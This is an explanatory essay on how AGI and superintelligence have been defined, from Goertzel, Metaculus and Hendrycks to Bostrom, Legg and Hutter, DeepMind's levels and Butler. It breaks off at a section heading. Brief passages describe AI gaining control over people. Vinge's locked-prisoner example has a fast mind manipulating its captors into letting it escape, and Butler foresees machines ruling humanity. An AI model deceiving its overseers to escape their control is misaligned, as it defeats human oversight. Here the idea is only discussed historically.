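The book came out in 2007. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, defined AGI "loosely speaking" as AI systems that:

- understand and control themselves to a reasonable degree;
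- can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts;
- can learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about when they were created.

The last requirement distinguishes AGI from a large bundle of narrow programs. MIRI illustrated this with "Kludge AI", a hypothetical system that joins many of the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Most people are also much better than average at only a few things, but a person who learns one job can use some of that knowledge in the next, which the Kludge AI might be unable to do.

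In their first chapter, Goertzel and Pennachin described AGI in more personal terms, as controlling itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Taken literally, this would exclude a machine that had no feelings but could do every job Gubrud had in mind in mines, factories and armies. It also brings back the question of whether a machine can have a mind, which doesn't arise when strong AI is defined by capability.

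### What the new name was meant to escape

Goertzel, Legg and Voss wanted to avoid several existing terms, including "artificial intelligence" itself. Voss complained that most computer scientists who graduated after the mid-1980s knew AI only in a "watered-down" form, as programs designed for one purpose. He wanted a distinctive identity for those who still pursued AI's original aim.

Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that people treated building AGI almost like building a perpetual motion machine, although no known law of physics rules it out. Earlier projects had not helped its reputation. Newell and Simon's early program, the General Problem Solver, could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but it didn't learn anything. Cyc, a project that began in the mid-1980s, employed people to enter common-sense knowledge as logical statements, and in Goertzel and Pennachin's view it drifted away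 from general intelligence. Goertzel organised a first workshop on AGI in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. He told Muehlhauser in an interview that he discovered there that many AI researchers had such ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations.

"Strong AI" was also available as a name, but Goertzel had two objections to it. First, its opposite was "weak AI," which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems. IBM's Deep Blue computer, for example, had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. Second, philosophers already used "strong AI" in Searle's sense, which Goertzel described as the idea that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. The term had become muddled even for Goertzel, whose description is closer to Russell and Norvig's version than to Searle's claim that the right program actually gives a computer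 a mind.

Goertzel and Pennachin rejected "human-level intelligence" for a different reason. People are much better at some things than at others, so there is no single human level, and it is hard to say what the phrase would mean for a machine that works nothing like a person. The objection is fair, but without a comparison to humans it is harder to tell when anyone has succeeded, and most later definitions of AGI restored that comparison.

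The old vocabulary was hard to give up, and Goertzel and Pennachin still used it in their preface. They wrote about scientists who believed in "the fundamental possibility of strong AI" when they reported how long it might take. The most optimistic serious estimates they had heard were five to ten years, and the most pessimistic were centuries.

### Strong AGI

The phrase "strong AGI" brings back the adjective "strong", which the term "AGI" was supposed to replace. The phrase has no standard definition. Writers usually use it to mean AGI that has passed a harder test than some other AGI, and the test depends on the context.

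One documented use of "strong AGI" comes from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a user applied the phrase to a list of tests in a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The user worried that a rigid model, unable to create truly new capabilities for itself, might still pass those tests. The bet's outcome would depend on whether the user felt comfortable calling the winning system AGI. A small number of bettors put the chance that the Metaculus question was too weak at 76 per cent.

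"Weak AGI" has a similar origin. It is the nickname that a different Manifold user gave to an easier Metaculus question, in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) uses a similar-sounding pair of labels to sort the political stakes of AGI, not how capable a machine is. It borrows the terms from international relations, where "high politics" covers the security of states and "low politics" covers matters such as trade.

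### Two Metaculus questions

The two Metaculus questions best show what difference a definition makes, because the same website asks for a date under each definition. One is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The other has the same wording without "weakly". In both cases, a single system has to pass all four tests.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
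|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge | Get at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas | Average at least 90 per cent on a large exam covering 57 subjects, with at least 75 per cent in each |
| Problem-solving | Do as well as the top quarter of students on the maths part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, from images of the pages | Solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
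| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that the reader needs knowledge of the world to interpret. In "The wardrobe won't go through the door because it is too wide," "it" must be the wardrobe.

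The questions also measure AI against different people. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* quotes the weak question's description of its tasks as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". According to Metaculus, the stricter question requires only that some humans can complete each test. A typical graduate would fail the programming test and probably the exam.

On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI. About 1,800 people had made forecasts for the first and about 1,900 for the second. Using the list of tests for general AI instead of the list for weakly general AI therefore makes the median forecast a little over four years later.

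That is a large difference, but people who agree on a definition differ by even more. On 30 October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the stricter question was June 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045, a range of more than 16 years that a clearer definition would not have removed.

The median forecast on the weak question was 18 October 2025 when the Manifold question about "weak AGI" opened. In the spring of 2026 it was 11 April 2028, and by July it had slipped another four months, even though AI systems had improved greatly. The tests themselves are probably part of the reason. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the machine fail. The Loebner contest has also stopped running. One Manifold user bet against weak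 AGI by the end of 2025 because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system. Companies have little commercial reason to show that their latest models can play a game from 1984, so the forecast date depends partly on when somebody arranges the tests.

### Hendrycks and colleagues' score for AGI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had led the teams that wrote the exam and the programming problems in the stricter question. In October 2025, he and more than thirty others tried to replace such lists with a systematic measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each.

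Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory by giving many people many different tests and looking at which scores tended to rise and fall together. They grouped closely related skills into broad abilities, such as reasoning or visual processing. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted these into ten areas, each worth up to 10 points, so a system that scored all 100 points would be an AGI.

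| Area | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in active attention | 2 | 4 |
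| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each area has smaller parts. In auditory processing, for example, GPT-5 got all 4 points for transcribing speech and 2 of 3 for the quality of its voice. It got no points for rhythm, musical judgement or handling the separate sounds that make up words.

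GPT-5's scores were uneven, which the total does not show. The model got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the zero for memory storage to amnesia, because a model has to be told about its work again in each new conversation. They warned that a system with 90 per cent overall and zero for memory storage would still be severely limited, and they recommended reporting all ten scores.

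Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that AI systems can use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. For example, a programmer can paste a company's entire code into a model's context, the text it can take into account at one time, so that the model doesn't need to remember the code. They called this a "contortion" and said it was expensive and would fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Nilsson would have accepted the workaround wherever it succeeded, because his test measures whether a machine can do the job.

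The points could reasonably be combined in other ways. If the weakest ability set the total score, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that weighting the abilities equally was only one option. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that, although the theory of human abilities is fixed, people must still decide how to adapt human tests for machines. It also finds the definition unclear on whether performance in response to a prompt is enough.

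Many people would also fall short of full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues used "well-educated" to mean somebody who has mastered everything on the list, so a graduate with no ear for music would lose a point.

Their definition is stricter than those on Metaculus in some ways and looser in others. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they left out six physical or sensory areas of human ability, including movement. A system could therefore score 100 per cent without being able to assemble the model car. Another could assemble the car and pass the other three tests but score zero for long-term memory storage, which neither Metaculus question tests directly.

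The scores are from 2025. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the scores don't settle any argument about newer models.

### Does AGI mean anything definite?

One such argument began on 6 September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had co-written *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks, but according to Forrester he then argued from a different list, ten requirements he had set out in a bet. Forrester thought several of them were closer to superintelligence.

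Critics of the term "AGI" can cite this as evidence that it has no stable meaning. People can choose an easy definition to claim that AGI has been achieved, or a hard one to deny it. Money can also influence which definition they choose. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, and object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also make billions.

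Fixing a test in advance hasn't solved the problem, because researchers tend to find ways to pass it without general intelligence. MIRI gives chess and driverless cars as examples. Newell and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, although they added that there might be some trick to it. In 1976 Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of an ultraintelligent machine. Chess programs later beat the best players but could still do nothing else. MIRI's writer suspected that an AI scientist in the 1960s would also have taken Google's driverless car for an AGI, but Google's engineers had made the car's task easier by precisely mapping almost every road beforehand.

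Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, doesn't think people have to agree on one definition of AGI. In *Do we already have AGI?*, he writes that definitions help us identify important concepts. Someone can call a 2026 language model an AGI to draw attention to how much it can do. On a more demanding definition, AGI arrives when an employer would prefer an AI to a human for almost any job, and Todd thought this had clearly not happened. The two claims are compatible as long as each speaker says which definition they are using.

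MIRI's main reply was that people often do useful work on things they can't define precisely. It pointed out that people calculated with numbers for thousands of years before anyone gave a rigorous account of what a number is. It added that engineers could improve a car's steering and braking without first agreeing on how much help from a human driver it could need and still count as self-driving.

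The early history of AGI gives this reply some support. Goertzel and Pennachin admitted in 2007 that general intelligence was "not a fully well-defined term". Their loose description was still enough to exclude a chess program and to bring together researchers who disagreed about how to build general intelligence. Goertzel deliberately kept the conferences that followed open to every approach.

A rough target can guide research because researchers can revise it as they learn more. MIRI's writer offered four tests as possible working definitions of AGI, in what he thought was increasing order of difficulty. The first was a 30-minute Turing test with sound and pictures. The second required a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar American house, and the third required it to enrol at a university and earn a degree. The fourth was Nilsson's employment test, which he preferred for the time being.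 He expected to choose a new working definition within 20 years, as AGI drew nearer.

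## What would it take for a machine to surpass humans in every domain?

To pass Nilsson's employment test, a machine would have to do people's jobs, but not better than everyone else. A superhuman machine would have to do better, though definitions differ on whom it must beat, at what, and by how much. Good described his ultraintelligent machine in 1965, and Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhumanity in 1993. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and another in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

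| Term | Whom the machine must beat | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (1965) | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far |
| Weak superhumanity (1993) | A human mind | Speed of thought | A million times, in Vinge's example |
| Strong superhumanity (1993) | A human mind | The kind of thinking it can do | Profoundly, though Vinge found it hard to say how |
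| Superintelligence (1998) | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| Superintelligence (2014) | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly |

Good's definition is the strictest, because a machine wouldn't qualify if even one clever person could keep up with it in one intellectual activity. He knew the computers of his day were nowhere near this. He wrote that they were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but less imaginative.

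In 1998, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as surpassing humans in "practically every field", which allows a few exceptions. He named three fields that must be included: scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A machine that excelled at physics but never noticed when it had offended someone would not meet his definition. He left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

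The 2014 wording, which *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes in a collection of definitions, no longer names any particular fields, and it compares the machine with "humans" without saying which ones. In his review of the book, *machine learning futures 6* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence criticized Bostrom for never defining intelligence itself. That may matter less than it seems, since one can compare two chess players without a theory of what makes somebody good at chess.

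### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge explained weak superhumanity by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly. An hour for the captors would be 114 years for the prisoner. Vinge thought that, given that much time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" for the captors that happened to lead to an escape.

Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours, and the dog presumably still wouldn't understand prime numbers. Vinge added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

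The dog example shows that speed can't supply a missing ability. It is weaker evidence about a fast human mind, because people can write down what they work out and build on it later. At a million times normal speed, a mind would live through about 50,000 years in a few weeks of outside time. Nobody knows how far one person would get in that time, and Vinge thought a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out by then.

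In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of anything that exists today.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind.

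Speed superintelligence is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity. Bostrom wrote that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Whether it would meet his general definition depends on the domain. A fast copy of an average person would outscore humans on any timed exam, but it might never compose a better symphony than Beethoven's, however many drafts it wrote.

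The collective form is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's 1998 claim that companies and the scientific community were not superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but he didn't consider them intellects, and they do badly at much that people find easy. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. In 2014 he partly avoided this conflict by requiring a collective superintelligence to outdo today's organisations as well as individuals.

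Organisations can sometimes react as fast as a person. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives the example of Target, an American shop chain, preventing the theft of chewing gum. An employee can step in as quickly as anyone would to protect their own gum. But the company has to plan this response beforehand by setting up procedures and incentives, which may take months or years.

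Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

### The typical person, the best person or everyone

The philosopher David Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, definitions that also appear in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. These standards are far apart in many fields. The average adult can't read a chest X-ray or play the violin, so a machine can beat the average adult at either and still not be good enough for a hospital or an orchestra.

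Beating the best person in each field is much harder. Nobody is the best at everything, so the machine would have to beat thousands of different people, each in their own field. It would also be difficult to show that it had beaten them all, because general wisdom has no equivalent of chess's world champion.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The people and the machines would do the same tasks under the same conditions. Their highest standard was the 99th percentile of the sample. They noted that one could instead require a machine to match the sample's best score, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

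Testing a machine against a sample of people can't establish that it surpasses every human. If a machine beat all of 1,000 people chosen at random, up to about 0.3 per cent of the population could still be better than it, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. That is 24 million out of eight billion people.

Good's definition and Bostrom's 1998 definition both compare the machine with individuals, but teams do much of the important work. Bostrom remarked that it took about 400 engineers to produce a new chip. A machine that was a better engineer than any one of them might still be unable to replace all 400, unless it ran fast enough or people could run enough copies of it.

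For this reason, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the standard much higher. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example of the minimum is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so perhaps ten times faster.

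The experts in this comparison may use only the technology of 2010, because people become more capable as their tools improve. Vinge thought that by 1993 somebody with a PhD and a good computer could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. Without the limit, in the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

To avoid this problem, Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once it did virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. They decided against this partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add nothing to the machine's thinking, they would still have to use the machine to produce things they found worthwhile.

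### What counts as a domain

Most of these definitions leave out physical work. Good wrote about intellectual activities and Bostrom about cognitive performance, so a machine could be superintelligent without being able to carry a sofa downstairs. But physical and intellectual work aren't always easy to separate. A surgeon needs steady hands as well as medical knowledge, and cooking in a stranger's kitchen takes a lot of planning.

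The number of domains also depends on where people draw the lines between them. Imagine a machine that beats everybody at mathematics but is poor at writing jokes and comforting children. If each counts as one domain, the machine wins in one out of three. If someone divides mathematics into 50 branches, the same machine wins in 50 out of 52, or 96 per cent, which many people would accept as "virtually all".

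A few tasks are impossible for a machine by their nature, such as giving an honest first-hand account of growing up in Glasgow. The word "virtually" in Bostrom's definition allows for these exceptions. His phrase "of interest" also excludes the many tasks that nobody cares about, but interests change over time, and few people in 1900 would have listed programming among theirs.

### Two machines with the same average

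Suppose that everyone has agreed on five domains and a score out of 100 for each. These scores are invented.

| | Median adult | Best person in each domain | Team of experts | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 92 |
| Programming | 10 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 92 |
| Medical diagnosis | 15 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 92 |
| Persuasion | 50 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 92 |
| Planning a house move | 60 | 80 | 85 | 50 | 82 |
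| **Average** | **31** | **88** | **93** | **90** | **90** |

Both machines average 90, so both are superhuman if the standard is the average score of the best people. If a superhuman machine has to win in every domain, only Machine B qualifies, because Machine A would plan a house move worse than the median adult. Neither is superhuman if the standard is the team of experts. Good might not have accepted even Machine B, because it beats the best people by only two points in each domain, and he wanted a machine that far surpassed them.

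The average also depends on how much each domain counts. If planning a house move counts twice, Machine A's average falls to 83, below the best people's 87, while Machine B's is still higher at 89. No set of weights could put Machine B behind the best people, because it scores higher than they do in every domain.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a rating system in which Machine A's high scores could not make up for its low one. Each family of abilities is scored separately, and a system reaches a given level only if it passes the threshold in every family. Within each family, only the system's worst result counts. The drawback is that one badly designed test could hold back an excellent machine.

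How much a weakness matters depends on what else it affects. Machine A could earn money from its mathematics and pay a removal firm. A lack of long-term memory, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5, would do more harm because it would impair the machine's work in almost every domain.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI a few years earlier, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing domains and weights by hand. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and expressed this as a formula.

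They described any situation as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent acts, the environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent uses what it has seen so far to choose its next action. In one of their examples, an agent on a playground slide can rest at the bottom for a small reward each time, or climb up for no reward and then get a larger one for sliding down. An agent that looks only one step ahead will stay at the bottom.

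An agent's universal intelligence is its average performance over every such environment, with simple environments counting more:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>*

The symbols mean the following:

- *π* is the agent, which could be a person, a program or anything else that chooses actions.
- *Υ*(*π*), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
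- *μ* is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Σ means that the terms for all these environments are added together.
- *V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>* is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
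- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the weight of the environment. It halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when *k* is 5. People answer 10 because they assume the simpler rule is more likely. Legg and Hutter wanted agents to do well on average if they make this assumption.

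The measure gives a specialist a very low score. Legg and Hutter's example was Deep Blue, the chess computer. If chess takes 100 bits to describe, playing it perfectly would add less than 10<sup>−30</sup> to Deep Blue's score. A basic learning program would gain far more by doing slightly better in one game that takes 10 bits to describe. One argument for the low score is that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

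AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has by definition the highest possible score on the scale. It always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, given everything it has seen and the weights above. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, place superintelligence somewhere between human-level AGI and AIXI.

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the more basic obstacle is *K*. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. Researchers can therefore find a short description, but they can't always prove that it is the shortest.

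Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing the agent in randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) tried this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but warned that building a practical test was not straightforward.

Legg and Hutter's choice of weights is also open to dispute. *K* depends on the programming language, which is set by the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Changing the machine alters each description length by at most a fixed amount, but that can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter admitted they had no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

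Legg and Hutter's formula is hard to use as a definition of superhuman AI because nobody knows how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether some learning programs might already have more universal intelligence than a person. If so, a machine could be superhuman on their scale and still be worse than people at most things people care about. The measure also does not account for how long an agent spends thinking, so taking ten years over each reply would not lower a machine's score.

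### The Levels of AGI

In 2023 a Google DeepMind group that again included Legg went back to comparing machines with people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorted systems by how well they perform and by whether their abilities are narrow or general. The group's examples show where it thought the field stood that year.

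| Level of performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri, Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert (at least the 90th percentile) | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
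| 4: Virtuoso, later renamed Exceptional (at least the 99th percentile) | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman (better than all humans) | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence, not yet achieved |

For levels 2 to 4, Morris and colleagues compared machines with adults who have the relevant skill. They would compare a program that writes English, for example, with people who are literate and fluent in English. This avoids the problem that the average adult can't do most specialised work.

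The bottom row shows that narrow superhuman AI already exists. AlphaZero taught itself to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. To move from the left of that row to the right, a system would have to outperform all humans at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

A machine could count as a superintelligence without surpassing humans in every domain, because a general system's level depends on how well it does at most tasks. Machine A in the invented table could qualify because it beats everyone in four of the five domains, even though it struggles with house moves. Genewein and colleagues' 2026 definition would exclude Machine A, because it requires a system to outperform large teams of experts on virtually all tasks. The definitions differ this much even though Legg co-wrote both papers.

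The framework is also limited by having only two columns, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised it for treating every system as one or the other. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), uses a graded scale of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a third column, "broad", between the two.

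### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Some critics think that "smarter than humans" is a confused idea. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so minds can't be ranked on a ladder with insects at the bottom and superintelligence at the top. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which most people couldn't do. Kelly expected AI to produce many different kinds of mind, each better than ours in some ways and worse in others.

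François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always tied to a particular situation. He thought a human brain is good at being human but doubted that it would cope in the body of an octopus. He later wrote, in a passage quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), that generality defined by reference to human thinking is "general" only in a limited sense. Yampolskiy concluded that humans aren't general intelligences. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar case and recommends judging machines by how quickly and efficiently they learn important new skills, including ones outside the human range.

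These are good reasons to distrust a single score, but they don't rule out a machine that surpasses people in every domain, because that claim doesn't depend on a single score. Machine B beats the best people at both mathematics and persuasion, and nobody has to decide how many points of persuasion are worth one point of mathematics to establish that. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) takes this approach for games, defining a superhuman AGI as one that outperforms a human player in at least one game and is never outperformed in any. Human experts must also judge its play to be no worse than average.

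Kelly argued that engineers can't make a design best in every respect at once, so a general-purpose machine will always do worse than specialised ones. That is often true when machines are compared with each other, but a superhuman machine has to outperform only people, who are also general-purpose and have to run on much less energy than a data centre. It could also consist of many specialised programs and a way to choose between them.

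This reply does without a common scale, so it leaves no way to say how much smarter a machine is than a person, or which of two machines is smarter if each wins in some domains. Anyone who talks about machine intelligence doubling every year needs such a scale.

Kelly's squirrel example also suggests that surpassing humans in every domain may be the wrong thing to worry about. Humans haven't surpassed squirrels in every domain, but humans decide which woods to cut down. A machine could likewise remain worse than us at several things and still have far more influence than we do over what happens.

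### The uneven abilities of AI in 2026

The most capable AI systems of 2026 look more like Machine A than Machine B. Genewein and colleagues listed some of their achievements, which came from different systems:

- In mathematics, OpenAI used AI to produce hundreds of manuscripts in a single batch. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.
- In programming, Jarred Sumner reported that AI had helped to translate Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in less than two weeks.
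- In computer security, OpenAI reported that AI had found and checked nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. The flaws could let somebody with limited access to a computer gain more control over it.

No single person could do that much work in the time. This is good evidence of superhuman speed and output, but weaker evidence of superhuman quality, because none of these was a contest with the best mathematicians or programmers. Two of the reports also come from the company that made the systems.

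How good a system seems also depends on what counts as part of the machine, because the same model can do better with different software around it. Burnell and colleagues recommended testing a whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admitted this was a bit like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

AI systems also have some abilities that lag behind the rest. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives estimates for several AI systems across eight groups of abilities. Google's two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates, but the pattern was broadly the same for every system. Knowledge of facts and meanings, language and social understanding were among their strongest abilities. Among the weakest were planning actions, working out how to use means to an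 end, and object permanence, which is the understanding babies acquire that things continue to exist when out of sight. This ranking compares a system's abilities with one another, so it doesn't by itself show that the weak ones are below human level.

Robots are worse than people at ordinary housework. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 report on the state of AI as evidence, and sets the human score at 100 per cent because people do such tasks routinely. Good and Bostrom would probably not have required a machine to surpass people at housework, at least not at the lifting and carrying.

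Nobody has filled in the whole table for a real system. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues listed ten broad mental faculties they thought a general intelligence would need. They found large gaps in the available tests for four of them: attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Many of the good tests were public, so their questions might have been in a model's training data.

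If progress stays this uneven, machines may never go through a stage of merely matching people. Machine A would need ten more points to plan a house move as well as the median adult. By the time it gained them, it would already be better than everyone alive at the other four tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the first real human-level AGI to be superhuman at many things already.

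## Who expected machines to outgrow people before 1965?

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then working in New Zealand, predicted that machines would one day rule the earth. Over the next hundred years several other people came to similar conclusions for different reasons. Butler thought that machines were evolving, the American historian Henry Adams thought that progress was speeding up towards a limit, and Turing thought that machines would learn to think and then overtake us. In 1965 Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one. None of these earlier thinkers had made that argument, though science-fiction writers had already used the idea in stories.

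### Butler's evolving machines

Butler read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand in 1859. He applied it to machinery in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, included in his *Canterbury Pieces*. Just as Darwin traced living things back to a few ancestors, Butler traced all machines back to the lever. He compared the lever with the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and concluded that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants. In his account, machines' usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. The pocket watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

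Butler wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He thought people were giving machines the power to regulate themselves, which would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He expected machines to be stronger than us and to have more self-control, with no jealousy or greed, but he didn't say they would be cleverer. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and the machines would probably treat people well because they would need them for feeding, repairs and building new machines.

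That protection would end if machines learned to reproduce. Butler said machines already helped to make other machines, but he thought it would be a long time before two steam engines could mate. He gave no date for the takeover. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves.

It is hard to know how seriously he meant this. Two years later, in the same newspaper, he called it a mistake to treat machines as rivals and described them instead as extra limbs. He called an umbrella an organ for keeping dry, and a railway train a foot that 500 people could own at once.

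According to Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a survey of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, Butler changed his mind again in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where machines live off people like parasites. People still do all the designing, and they spend enormous effort on making machines "breed better and better" because they believe it is in their own interest. This is a stronger argument than the one in the letter, because it explains why people might go on improving machines even if they would be worse off in the end.

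### Evolution without a breeder

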